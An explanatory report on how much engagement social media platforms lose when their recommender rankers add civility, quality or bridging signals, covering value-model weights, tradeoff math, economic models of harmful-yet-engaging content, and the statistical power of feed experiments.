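# The Engagement Cost of Adding Societal Goals to Recommender Systems

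## What is added to a recommender's objective, and what counts as a cost?

A recommender, or ranker, is software that chooses and orders the items a user sees in a feed. Most large social media platforms rank mainly by predicted engagement, which is how likely a user is to click, like, comment on, share or keep watching an item. Instagram and Twitter switched to this method in 2016, and Reddit in 2021.

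The content people engage with can differ from the content they are glad to have seen. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared Twitter's engagement-based feed with a newest-first one. The engagement-based feed amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side, and users said those posts made them feel worse. In a statement reported by Social Media Today, Pinterest acknowledged that optimizing purely for engagement can surface clickbait and even harmful content.

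Researchers and platforms have therefore tried adding societal signals to the ranking. A societal signal is any score added to promote civility, quality, wellbeing or social cohesion, rather than because it predicts engagement. Whether platforms can practically use such signals depends on how much engagement they lose by doing so. That loss depends on what the signal is, how the ranker uses it and which kind of loss is counted.

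### How a ranker orders a feed

X, formerly Twitter, is the best-documented case because it published its ranking code and working weights in August 2026. When a user opens the For You feed, the system first gathers a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. Filters before and after ranking remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026). A machine-learning model estimates how likely the user is to respond to each remaining post in various ways, such as liking it, replying to it, reposting it or muting its author. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the code by the blogger JOPR, counts about sixty such predictions per post. The ranker multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the products and, after a few adjustments, sorts the posts by their totals. It selects fifty posts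 and shows 35. Facebook works in much the same way, with more than 100 prediction models feeding a "relevance score", according to Meta.

*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian article on the release, gives the weights as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for a copied link, −43.2 for a tap on "not interested" and −234 for a report. As the article explains, one report does not cancel 468 likes, because the weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of what other users have done, and a report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like. For example, if the chance of a like is 5% and the chance of a report is 0.005%, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.012.

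Platforms also change these numbers often. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) notes that X's reply weight was 13.5 in the code it released in 2023 and 5 in August 2026.

The formula that turns predictions into a score is the value model. With a societal signal added, it reads:

score = w₁·p(click) + w₂·p(reply) + … + λ·s

Each p is a predicted probability (for watch time, a predicted number of seconds), each w is the weight on that prediction, s is the societal signal for the post, and λ is the weight on that signal. Real value models are more complicated. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, describe a core of weighted engagement predictions, often with hundreds of further terms and context-dependent adjustments. Their paper came out of a day-long workshop with staff from seven major platforms,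 and much of the vocabulary used here comes from it.

This invented example shows how λ affects post scores. A click has weight 1, a reply has weight 5, and s is a civility score between 0 and 1. The last four columns give each post's score at four values of λ.

| Post | p(click) | p(reply) | s | λ = 0 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: insult aimed at a rival party | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
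| B: celebrity teaser | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| C: local news report | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 1.30 |
| D: neighbour's thank-you note | 0.10 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.20 |

Ranked by engagement alone, the order is A, B, C, D. At λ = 0.3, the news report (C) moves above the teaser (B), and the order becomes A, C, B, D. At λ = 0.4, the news report also moves above the insult (A), and the order becomes C, A, B, D. At λ = 1, the insult is last, and the order is C, D, B, A.

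C has 0.10 less weighted engagement than B and 0.4 more civility, so putting C first gives up 0.10 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25 of engagement per unit of civility. This ratio is the exchange rate, the engagement given up for one more unit of the societal signal, and the two posts swap places when λ passes 0.25. Ranking D above B gives up 0.30 of engagement for 0.5 of civility, a rate of 0.6, so it needs a λ above 0.6. λ is therefore the most predicted engagement the ranker will give up for one more unit of the signal. Its size means little outside its own formula because it depends on the scale of s and of the other weights.

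Suppose the user reads only the top two posts. At λ = 0, the platform expects 0.60 clicks and 0.12 replies from them. At λ = 0.3, it expects 0.40 clicks and 0.14 replies, so clicks fall by a third while replies rise. At λ = 1, both are half their values at λ = 0.

### What the signal can be

The simplest signal is a quality signal, a score that an item receives regardless of who views it. LinkedIn, for instance, predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice" and uses the prediction in ranking. Toxicity and clickbait scores are also quality signals. Paid raters, classifiers trained on raters' labels, and hand-written rules can all produce such scores.

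A bridging signal favours items that people on opposing sides value, or items written in a way thought to win approval from both sides. Twitter's Birdwatch, now Community Notes, is the standard example. Users write notes that add context to a post, and the algorithm prioritizes notes supported by people on both sides of whatever divides opinion on that post.

Item-level surveys address a different problem, the ambiguity of clicks. Jonathan Stray of UC Berkeley, one of the workshop's organizers, told Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that a click does not show what the user's experience was after reading the article or watching the video. Facebook asks some users whether a post was "worth your time" and trains a model on the answers to predict what each user would say about each candidate post. That prediction can serve as s. Predicting a survey answer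 is technically the same task as predicting a click. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys.

The predictions are rough, however. One platform put their typical correlation with actual answers at around 0.2, so the model accounts for about 4% of the variation. The wording of the question also matters. Cunningham and colleagues point out that "worth your time" is a low bar, which does little to separate somewhat worthwhile posts from very worthwhile ones.

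User-level surveys ask people about their whole experience on a platform. Meta's TRIPS survey asked Facebook and Instagram users whether they had come across bullying, nudity, misinformation and other problems in the past seven days. The answers aren't tied to individual posts, so they can't be used directly as s in the formula. Platforms mostly use these surveys to judge a ranking change after making it.

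No large platform ranks purely by engagement, so a platform that tests one of these signals adds it to a ranker that already weighs other things. X, for example, already gives weight to "not interested", which is not a measure of engagement. Stray guesses that nobody has ranked by engagement alone since about 2014 or 2015. A field experiment therefore measures the engagement cost of moving further away from pure engagement ranking, which can differ a good deal from the cost of the first move away from it.

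### Reordering, removing and adding

Raising λ reorders the feed, but a platform can get a similar effect without s by changing the weights on engagement. In 2021 Facebook stopped giving political posts credit for predicted comments and shares. X made a comparable change in 2026. Its former head of product, Nikita Bier, said in a post quoted by 404 Media that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to users seeing ragebait, because users who replied angrily were shown more of it. X responded by giving more weight to predicted replies to friends' posts. Bier called this a "15x boost", but by JOPR's reading, the published code adds 15 to the base weight of 5, which makes the weight four times as large.

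Removing content is a blunter approach. *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues, 2023) explains that Instagram makes some sensationalist or misleading content ineligible for recommendation, however much engagement it attracts. The engagement cost of a removal depends heavily on what replaces the removed item. If the insult is removed from the invented feed above, the top two items become the teaser and the news report, and weighted engagement falls from 1.20 to 0.90. The platform loses 0.30, less than half of the 0.70 that the insult was worth. If nothing replaced the insult, the platform would lose the full 0.70. Partly for this reason, X selects 50 posts to show 35, so that it has spares to replace those dropped by late safety checks.

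Adding brings in items that were never among the candidates. Facebook does this routinely to help users discover content, mixing in recommended posts after it ranks the posts from a user's connections. A platform or a researcher could insert bridging posts or reliable news in the same way. The cost is whatever the new items push down or off the screen, and the benefit is limited by the supply of good items, which reordering alone cannot increase.

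### Four things called "cost"

When someone reports that a change to a feed was cheap, they may have measured any of four things.

Engagement per item, meaning clicks, likes, comments or shares on the posts shown, is the easiest measure to record and also the easiest to misread. In the example, λ = 0.3 reduces clicks but increases replies, so whether it appears to lower engagement depends on which of the two is counted.

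Active time is the number of minutes a user spends with the platform open in front of them. It can move in the opposite direction from clicks, since people may click on a misleading headline and then stop reading. Because of this, YouTube switched in 2012 from maximizing clicks alone to maximizing a mixture of clicks and watch time. It reported that clicks dropped in the short term and retention rose in the long term.

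Retention means whether users keep coming back, and platforms track it by daily or monthly active users or by the number of sessions. Executives care about it more than about any single click, but platforms cannot measure it from a single post. Cunningham and colleagues found no agreed way to work out which weights in the value model maximize retention. Experiments must be large and long, so a platform can try only a few settings. Observational data are plentiful, but differences between users introduce biases that no one can credibly remove.

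Revenue comes last in the chain. For an ad-funded platform, it is roughly the number of active users times minutes per user times ads per minute times the price of an ad. If a new ranker cuts minutes per user by 2% but raises active users by 2%, revenue barely changes, but a test that measured only minutes per user would show a loss. Ad prices can also change, because advertisers do not want to appear beside harmful posts.

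### Four places to put a goal

The claim that platforms "maximize engagement" is ambiguous in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a metric can be an objective.

| Level | What people use it for | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Overall target for a team or the whole firm | Daily active users, revenue, share of views that go to rule-breaking posts |
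| Holdout goal | Team target, usually over 6–12 months, measured against users who did not get the new features | Change in impressions, daily active users, quality |
| Launch test | Decision to ship a feature, usually after 1–2 weeks | Change in clicks, impressions, quality |
| Ranking formula | Scoring each item for each user | Predicted click, predicted quality |

A holdout is a randomly chosen group that stays on the old system for months or years. An impression is one showing of an item to a user.

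People who seem to disagree about a recommender's objective are often describing different things. Arcamona and colleagues, several of whom worked on Instagram's policies, write that Instagram's goal in ranking is user value, not the longest possible stay. Ravi Iyer, who spent four and a half years at Meta and helped organize the workshop, told Hendrix that engagement terms have always been dominant in ranking. Both can be true, since the first describes a company goal and the second a formula.

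The levels can also conflict within one firm. A civility term might help retention over a year and still never ship because clicks fell during the two-week launch test.

### The dispute

One side holds that a platform funded by engagement cannot afford a healthier feed, because advertising income depends on attention, and divisive and sensational posts hold attention. A ranker that demotes those posts would therefore lose money, and a firm answerable to shareholders would not accept that for long. On this view, λ stays near zero unless someone outside the company forces it up.

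The other side accepts that ranking by engagement benefits platforms but denies that pushing it to the limit does. Stray argues that ranking by engagement is good for long-term retention, and that putting more weight on quality improves retention further. If so, the cost is negative in the long run, and platforms that ignore quality are making a business mistake. Most participants in the workshop leaned this way. Their opinion carries some weight because they had seen internal experiments that outsiders have not, though several worked for the platforms in question and much of what they knew was not made public. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, say they know of no clear public evidence on whether survey signals help retention.

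Iyer gave a less flattering reason why a platform might pass up a change that would eventually make up for its initial losses. He said it is hard to convince someone that something that hurts their current metrics will be good in two years.

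## Why should a societal goal cost engagement, and when might it cost nothing?

Both sides of that dispute can be right, because the engagement lost by giving a societal signal more weight depends on how much weight it already has. A ranker that maximizes engagement loses almost no engagement when it first gives a little weight to something else. After that, each further unit of quality reduces engagement by more than the one before.

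A small λ swaps only posts that were nearly tied on engagement, so each swap loses little engagement. A larger λ also swaps posts that were far apart, and those swaps lose more.

### The derivation

Let E(λ) be the average engagement when the weight is λ, and let Q(λ) be the average quality of what users see, where "quality" stands for whatever the societal signal measures. The ranker picks the ranking with the highest value of E + λQ. At a maximum, a tiny step in any direction makes no first-order difference. Moving to the ranking for a slightly larger weight is such a step, so whatever it adds to λQ it must take from E:

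E′(λ) = −λ · Q′(λ)

E′ and Q′ are the rates at which engagement and quality change as λ rises. At λ = 0 the right-hand side is zero, so engagement is flat there while quality is already rising. If quality rises at a steady rate k, the total loss of engagement is kλ²/2. Doubling a small λ therefore doubles the gain in quality and quadruples the loss of engagement.

The equation also shows that λ is the engagement lost per unit of quality only for the last unit gained. Each earlier unit reduces engagement by less, so the total loss can never exceed λ times the total gain in quality. In a single feed, E and Q jump as posts swap, but averaging over millions of feeds smooths the curve.

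### A worked example

Suppose each candidate post has an engagement score e and a quality score q, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The platform shows the post with the highest e + λq.

That sum has a standard deviation of √(1 + λ²). On average, the winning post's engagement is 1/√(1 + λ²) of what it would be at λ = 0, and its quality is λ/√(1 + λ²) of what the platform could get by ranking on quality alone. Neither fraction depends on the number of candidates. The table gives the results, along with those for a correlation of −0.5 between e and q.

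| λ | Engagement advantage lost (no correlation) | Quality reached (no correlation) | Engagement advantage lost (correlation −0.5) | Quality reached (correlation −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | −50% |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 10% | 0.4% | −42% |
| 0.5 | 10.6% | 45% | 13.4% | 0% |
| 1 | 29.3% | 71% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 55.3% | 89% | 100% | 87% |

The losses are percentages of the shown post's lead over an average post, so they are larger than the percentage losses in total engagement. If an average post would get 100 clicks and the most engaging one 150, the lead is 50 clicks. A loss of 10.6% of that lead is 5.3 clicks, or 3.5% of the 150.

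When engagement and quality scores are negatively correlated, ranking by engagement alone favors posts of below-average quality. Adding a small weight on quality still loses almost no engagement, but the platform has to give up 13.4% of its engagement advantage to get back to average quality. To reach half of the attainable quality, it has to give up 50%, compared with 13.4% when the scores are unrelated. With a positive correlation of 0.5, ranking by engagement alone already reaches half of the attainable quality, so the platform gets there without giving up any engagement.

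### The frontier

A ranking is Pareto optimal if no other ranking improves one goal without worsening the other. Together, these rankings form the Pareto frontier, which in the uncorrelated example is a quarter circle. Bayiz, Amini and Topcu (2026), in *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection*, note that a platform can reach the frontier by sorting posts by their original value plus a multiple of their credibility, provided that users are less likely to see posts further down. Changing the multiple moves the ranking along the frontier. Ranking by engagement alone is also Pareto optimal, so a ranking on the frontier is not necessarily a good one. *Bipartite Ranking From Multiple Labels* (2025) points out that a ranker can meet the definition and still be undesirable because it pursues one goal at the complete expense of another.

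Outsiders who re-rank a feed, for example with a browser extension, usually cannot see the platform's scores. Bayiz and colleagues tested a substitute method that raises credible posts while penalizing departures from the original order. On feeds assembled from X posts, with the logarithm of likes used as the platform's score, this method came within 7% of the frontier, and within 4% for users who read about five posts per visit. An outside experiment may therefore slightly overstate how much engagement the platform would lose by making the same change itself.

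*Personalized Rankings and User Engagement* (Moehring, 2023) estimated a frontier for Reddit's largest politics community, measuring engagement by comments. Moehring used Reddit's public code to identify when one post's score had just overtaken another's, and estimated the effect of position from the jump in comments at that point. Moving from second place to first raised a post's comments by 43.6%. Moehring then estimated users' tastes and simulated new orderings of the top 25 posts.

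In simulations, ranking only by engagement with credible publishers cut total engagement by 5.0% compared with the engagement-maximizing order. It raised those publishers' share of the average user's engagement from 79% to 90%. An intermediate weight achieved 6.8 of those 11 percentage points with a 2.0% loss, close to the 1.9% expected if, as predicted, the loss grows with the square of the gain. Gaining the remaining 4.2 points reduced engagement by another 3.0%, more than twice as much per point. The simulations held users' tastes fixed and cannot show whether users would have come back more or less often.

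The position effect is also a reason to distrust a common kind of success report, in which engagement rises on the posts a new ranker promotes. For example, Facebook's *Showing More High Quality Content* (2013) reported that a test group liked, commented on and shared high-quality posts significantly more after a new ranker placed them higher. Almost any post gets more engagement when it moves up, so the cost has to be measured across the whole feed.

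### When the result fails

The first small weight on a societal goal leaves engagement unchanged only if the ranker already maximizes the same engagement that the experiment measures. Reddit's actual ranking at the time was simple and far from optimal. Moehring's credibility-maximizing order produced 5.0% less engagement than the best possible ranking but 16.6% more than Reddit's actual one. Whether a ranker lowers or raises engagement can therefore depend on the baseline.

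When the current ranker maximizes something other than the measured metric, putting a small weight λ on the societal goal can move that metric either way. The metric rises if, among posts the ranker scores equally, those that better serve the societal goal also do better on the metric. For example, a ranker tuned for clicks might gain watch time from a clickbait penalty. Engagement can also rise in practice. Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* describes a field experiment in which time spent on X increased.

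Large platforms already give some weight to quality, so they may also have already made the quality improvements that lose little engagement. If that weight is 0.5, for example, the next unit of quality lowers engagement by 0.5 units.

Poor predictions can make the tradeoff between engagement and quality better or worse. If the quality signal picks up something that the engagement model misses, adding the signal can improve engagement. A noisy quality signal makes the tradeoff worse, because the platform loses just as much engagement for a smaller gain in quality. In the worked example, a signal with a correlation of 0.2 with true quality reaches 9% of the attainable quality at λ = 0.5 instead of 45%, while the loss of engagement advantage is still 10.6%. One platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 for its survey predictions.

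Removing posts outright is a large step. Suppose the platform in the example has 50 candidates, deletes the 25 with the lowest quality and shows the most engaging of the rest. It loses about 13% of its engagement advantage and reaches about 35% of the attainable quality. Reordering would reach the same quality while losing only about 6%. Deletion loses more because it discards very engaging posts that just miss the cut-off and ignores differences in quality among the posts that remain.

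### Are better posts less engaging?

How much engagement a platform must give up for a given level of quality therefore depends heavily on the correlation between the two. Cunningham and colleagues wrote up a workshop at which many of the platform staff said they had found this correlation to be negative. The staff said this did not hold everywhere but that the correlation was large enough to be an important problem. Several had found it was stronger for political and health content, and some reported a negative correlation between quality and sharing, especially for posts that had passed through long chains of reshares.

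Some of the evidence for this is public. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with content as it approaches the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it. A 2019 internal Facebook analysis found that posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to count as low quality on the company's own scoring system. In another from 2020, users rated the posts with the widest reach as "bad for the world" more often than average. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) found that people shared posts about the opposing political side about twice as often as posts about their own.

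The largest cross-platform comparison found a much weaker relationship. Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, analysed more than ten million posts with news links on seven platforms. They compared each user's posts only with that user's other posts, so differences in follower numbers could not explain the result. Links to the lowest-quality sites got about 7% more likes and reshares than links to the highest-quality ones. The pattern held on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order, so ranking algorithms cannot be the whole explanation.

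A one-standard-deviation increase in source quality was associated with a decrease in engagement of only 0.011 standard deviations. If predicted engagement were related to quality that weakly, the trade-off would be almost the same as in the uncorrelated example. Moehring's simulation is consistent with this. Ranking by predicted engagement left the average share of credible news at 79%, the same as a random shuffle, but the effect differed among users, and 41% ended up with less credible news.

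Both studies measure quality by the publisher, which misses clickbait, insults and recycled memes. The insiders had a wider range of quality scores and could see predictions for individual users, so their reports deserve weight, but none of them gives a correlation that could go into the table.

Data from feeds that a platform has already ranked are a poor guide to the true correlation between engagement and quality. Chronological feeds on Facebook in 2020 contained a 70% higher share of content from untrustworthy sources than the normal feed, but Cunningham and colleagues explain that the normal ranker also included quality terms, so the difference doesn't show that engagement ranking favours quality. In the worked example with a correlation of −0.5, a weight of 0.5 on quality brings it back to average. Comparing that feed with an unranked one would show no relationship between engagement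 and quality, and with any larger weight the ranked feed would have the higher quality of the two.

Correlating quality with engagement among the posts that users saw is no safer. Suppose the true correlation is −0.5 and the platform shows the top 10% of posts by engagement alone. Among those posts the correlation shrinks to about −0.23, because their engagement varies little. If the platform instead shows the top 10% by e + q, the selection makes the correlation too negative. Two unrelated scores then have a correlation of about −0.71 among the posts shown, because a post with low engagement needs high quality to be selected. An unbiased estimate needs data on posts that the ranker did not select.

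### When engagement and welfare part ways

Two economic models describe users who are worse off for spending more time on a platform, contrary to this report's assumption so far that engagement is worth having. The models correspond roughly to the two sides of the dispute over whether a healthier feed loses money.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2024), in *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media*, support the pessimists. In their model a user chooses how much time t to spend, to maximize

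u(t, h) − w(1 + a)t

Here h is the share of harmful content, w is the value of the user's time and a is the amount of advertising. A user stays away if even their best result is too low. The platform earns its money from ads.

Harmful content makes every user worse off, but it can also make it harder to stop using the platform. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who dislikes toxic posts but cannot help reading the comments under them. (The paper's own survey found that toxic posts had mixed effects on welfare.) Showing more harmful content therefore keeps some users on the platform for longer and drives others away. If the added time outweighs the lost users, and ad prices do not fall too far, the platform profits from the harm, and a civility signal would permanently cost it money.

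Charging for subscriptions removes the incentive to show harmful content, because such content lowers what users will pay. The incentive can return if users value a platform more when others are active on it. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues show that a subscription platform may then show harmful content if this raises total activity and its user base is large and not very sensitive to price. Competition does not reliably remove the incentive either. In *Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026), platforms may show more harmful content when users leave a dominant platform.

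Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* how a platform can fail to make its users happy even when that is its only goal. In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. When an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay.

Let v be the average value of an item to the reflective self, where 1 is the value of doing something else. Let r be the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more, and m the chance that the impulsive self does. Kleinberg and colleagues call m "moreishness", after snacks that are hard to stop eating. A session begins with items the user wants, 1/(1 − r) of them on average, and continues with m/(1 − m) items the user would rather have skipped:

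session length = 1/(1 − r) + m/(1 − m)

benefit to the user = (v − 1)/(1 − r) − m/(1 − m)

If v = 1.5 and r = 0.8, a session with m = 0 lasts 5 items and the benefit is 2.5. Raising m to 0.5 lengthens the session to 6 items and cuts the benefit to 1.5. Improving the content instead, so that r rises to 0.83, also lengthens the session to 6 items but raises the benefit to 3. A platform that measures only session length cannot tell the two changes apart.

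If the platform keeps raising m, sessions grow to 7.5 items, where the user's benefit is zero. Beyond that, the reflective self stops visiting and engagement drops to zero, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to quitting "cold turkey". They prove that when the platform can change only m, maximizing session length always leaves the user with no benefit.

Maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing the user's benefit if no content is very moreish and all of it has similar value. But a standard value model cannot separate impulsive appeal from considered appeal. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* shows that a weighted sum like X's lets quick reactions replace considered ones at a fixed rate, so a post can score well from quick reactions alone.

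This model supports the optimists only under some conditions. A signal that makes the feed less moreish shortens sessions immediately, and it improves retention only among users who would otherwise have quit. When users are not close to quitting, the platform loses session time and gains no retention. The model also assumes that people correctly foresee how much they will regret a visit, which makes them quicker to leave than real users may be.

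A platform could survey users after sessions of different lengths to find out which kind of content it has. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if satisfaction first rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish.

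## How is the cost measured, and how small a cost can a test detect?

If a small weight on a societal signal reduces engagement as little as the theory predicts, only a very sensitive experiment will detect the loss. The evidence comes from four kinds of experiment: short tests run by the platform, long holdouts, browser extensions that rewrite the feeds of paid volunteers, and lab studies with simulated feeds. A large platform can detect losses nearly a hundred times smaller than a study with a few hundred volunteers can.

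### Tests run by the platform

In a launch test, the platform randomly assigns some users to a new ranker and compares them with users on the old one. *UniFormer* (2026), for example, describes a seven-day test on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, with 5% of traffic on a new ranking model. The platform can choose from all its posts and log what users do on every device. Users don't have to volunteer or install anything, so the groups are large and resemble the platform's ordinary users.

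The main weakness of these tests is that they are short. Few users leave a platform within a week, and some early effects fade, since people may click more just because the feed looks different. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) describes a platform that checked for this by swapping its two test groups for two weeks after the first month. The effects kept the same sign and size. Outsiders also see only the results that companies choose to publish, and these are mostly from changes that worked.

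A holdout runs for longer than a launch test, so it can reveal slow changes in retention that a launch test would miss. *KuaFu* (2026) reports that a shopping platform kept 5% of its users on an old recommender for ten months after the full release of a new one. The new version raised the value of goods sold by 1.37%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.71% to 2.03%. However, many holdouts measure the combined effect of everything a team has shipped, rather than the cost of one signal.

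### Rewriting the feed in the browser

Outsiders cannot change a platform's ranker, but they can change what it delivers to people who agree to take part. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, give a practical guide to doing this with a browser extension. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used the method on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 US election. Theirs is the field experiment, mentioned earlier, in which time spent on X increased. It worked as follows:

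1. When a participant opened a feed, the extension intercepted the posts before the browser displayed them. It took the first 50 posts on X and Reddit. On Facebook, which sends posts in small groups, it took 10 and then another 35.
2. The extension sent the text to the researchers' server, where language models scored each post for qualities such as compassion or insult.
3. The server reordered the posts by score, leaving ads and posts without text in place. Some of the rankers also removed posts or inserted new ones.
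4. The server returned the posts after a fixed 500 milliseconds in every arm. The control group's posts made the same trip and came back in their original order.
5. Every minute, the extension recorded whether the platform was the active page. It also logged the posts displayed and actions such as likes.

The delay has to be equal in both groups because people may use a slow site less. If only the re-ranked feeds were slow, the effect of waiting would be measured as a cost of the new ranker. Stray and colleagues also phased the delay in over each participant's first two weeks, before re-ranking began. In an earlier experiment on X, Piccardi and colleagues added about three seconds to the first load, and only 24 of 1,256 participants mentioned noticing it. Even so, both groups use a slower site than normal.

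The method works only on computers, but most social media use happens on phones. Stray and colleagues recruited people who used Chrome and did at least 30% of their social media browsing on a desktop or laptop. If an annoyed participant switches to a phone, the browser extension records a loss of time on the platform that didn't happen.

Participants are also unusual. More than 250,000 people started the screening survey, 17,095 installed the extension, and the analysis included the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week. Excluding those who quit earlier does not bias the comparison, because everyone saw the normal feed for at least the first 14 days, so the new rankers could not have caused them to leave. Later dropout is more of a concern. By 10 January, 5,294 people still had the extension, and 3,739 completed the final survey. Completion rates did not differ significantly between the arms,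 so dropout is less likely to have biased the comparison, but the remaining volunteers are still not typical users.

The extension receives only posts that the platform has already selected, so it can push a hostile post down but cannot raise a civil post that the platform left out. Three of the five rankers got around this by inserting posts that the researchers had collected elsewhere.

### Simulated feeds

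In a lab study, participants use an imitation of the platform. Researchers choose every post, so all participants can see the same ones, which removes much of the variation between people and makes small effects easier to find. But the feed has no posts from participants' real friends, and people may behave differently when they know they're being watched. A simulated feed can show whether people like or share civil posts less often than hostile ones. It doesn't measure active time or retention well, because participants are there to complete a study and have no habit of visiting the site.

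### Difference-in-differences

Random groups are never exactly alike. Before Stray and colleagues changed anything, the people assigned to the new rankers were spending 1.1 minutes a day more on Facebook than the control group, and 0.9 minutes less on X. Difference-in-differences deals with such gaps by comparing changes instead of levels. Here is an invented example, in minutes per day:

| | Before | After | Change |
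|---|---|---|---|
| New ranker | 12.0 | 10.5 | −1.5 |
| Control | 11.0 | 10.0 | −1.0 |
| Difference | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The new ranker's estimated effect is −0.5 minutes. Its group lost 1.5 minutes between the two periods, but the control group also lost 1 minute, perhaps because an election had ended. Comparing the groups only in the "after" column would misleadingly show a gain of half a minute.

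This assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Randomization makes that true on average, but a group that happens to start high tends to fall back, because part of its lead came from a few unusually busy weeks. If only 80% of the initial gap would have lasted, the new-ranker group should have finished 0.8 minutes ahead. It finished 0.5 ahead, so the loss is 0.3 minutes, not 0.5.

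In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, drift of this kind would lower the estimate for Facebook and raise the one for X, the same directions as the effects they reported. The initial gaps were small enough to be due to chance, and drift may explain little of the result. Subtracting only the lasting part of each gap would help show how much it explains.

Many platforms routinely make that kind of adjustment with a method called CUPED (Controlled-experiment Using Pre-Experiment Data). It estimates from the experiment's own data how much of a baseline gap carries over, and subtracts only that much. *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) cites its use at Netflix, Microsoft and Meta.

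### The smallest detectable cost

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that an experiment would usually find statistically significant, where "usually" conventionally means 80% of the time. As a fraction of the average, it is

minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × √(2/n) × (standard deviation ÷ mean)

with n users per arm. The last two factors multiply to give the standard error, which is how far the measured difference typically strays from the true one by chance. A result is significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of clearing that bar, the true effect must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, which makes 2.8.

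The ratio of standard deviation to mean is large because some people use social media far more than others. Among the Facebook users in Stray and colleagues' sample, the average at the start was 11 minutes a day on a computer, the median was under 3 and the standard deviation was 23, a ratio of about 2.1. With a ratio of 2, the detectable effects are:

| Users per arm | No baseline data | Correlation with baseline 0.5 | Correlation with baseline 0.8 |
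|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 32% | 28% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 7.9% | 6.9% | 4.8% |
| 100,000 | 2.5% | 2.2% | 1.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.79% | 0.69% | 0.48% |
| 5,000,000 | 0.35% | 0.31% | 0.21% |

Halving the detectable effect takes four times as many users. The last two columns show what CUPED adds. If users' time before the experiment and their time during it have a correlation of ρ, CUPED multiplies the detectable effect by √(1 − ρ²). A correlation of 0.8 helps as much as having 2.8 times as many users, but a correlation of 0.5 helps little. Plain difference-in-differences multiplies the detectable effect by √(2(1 − ρ)) instead. This is nearly as good as CUPED at a correlation of 0.8, but below 0.5 it makes the estimate noisier than using no baseline data. Neither method removes errors that arise when one user's feed affects another user. *Network Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2026) confirms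 this for CUPED in simulations.

The smallest effect a finished study could detect is 2.8 times its published standard error. Stray and colleagues report a standard error of 0.131 minutes for their estimate of time on Facebook with all five rankers combined, so they could detect a change of about 0.37 minutes a day. That is roughly 7% of the 5.5-minute average, which includes participants who never used Facebook.

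The 7% figure may be optimistic. For the sample's size and baseline spread, the formula gives a smallest detectable effect of about 17% before any adjustment. Adjustment would lower this to 7% only if people's Facebook time before and after the change had a correlation above 0.9, which is high for an experiment lasting months. With a correlation of 0.8, difference-in-differences would detect an effect of about 11%.

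### The changes platforms act on

Platforms care about much smaller changes than that. Najmi (2016), writing from Google in *Variance and significance in large-scale online services*, said that a mature online service would often consider a change of about 1% practically significant. Several improvements of 2% or 3% would add up to a substantial gain over a year.

Recent reports from platforms describe even smaller gains as successes. *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Cold-start Recommendation* (2026), which covers a short-video service with hundreds of millions of daily users, states that a 1% improvement is usually large. In the *UniFormer* test at Kuaishou, time spent rose by 0.10% in the main app and 0.26% in its lighter version. *Optimizing Recall or Relevance?* (2025) reports gains of 0.22% in time spent and 0.05% in daily active users on a platform serving billions.

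A civility signal that cut active time by 1% would therefore cancel ten improvements the size of the one on Kuaishou's main app. A study with 600 people per arm would almost certainly fail to detect that loss, and would usually fail to detect even a 10% loss.

Small studies also exaggerate the effects they find. With 600 users per arm and no baseline data, an estimate must exceed about 23% to be statistically significant. If the true loss is 5%, any significant estimate of the loss will be at least four and a half times the true value.

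### Why "not significant" does not mean "no cost"

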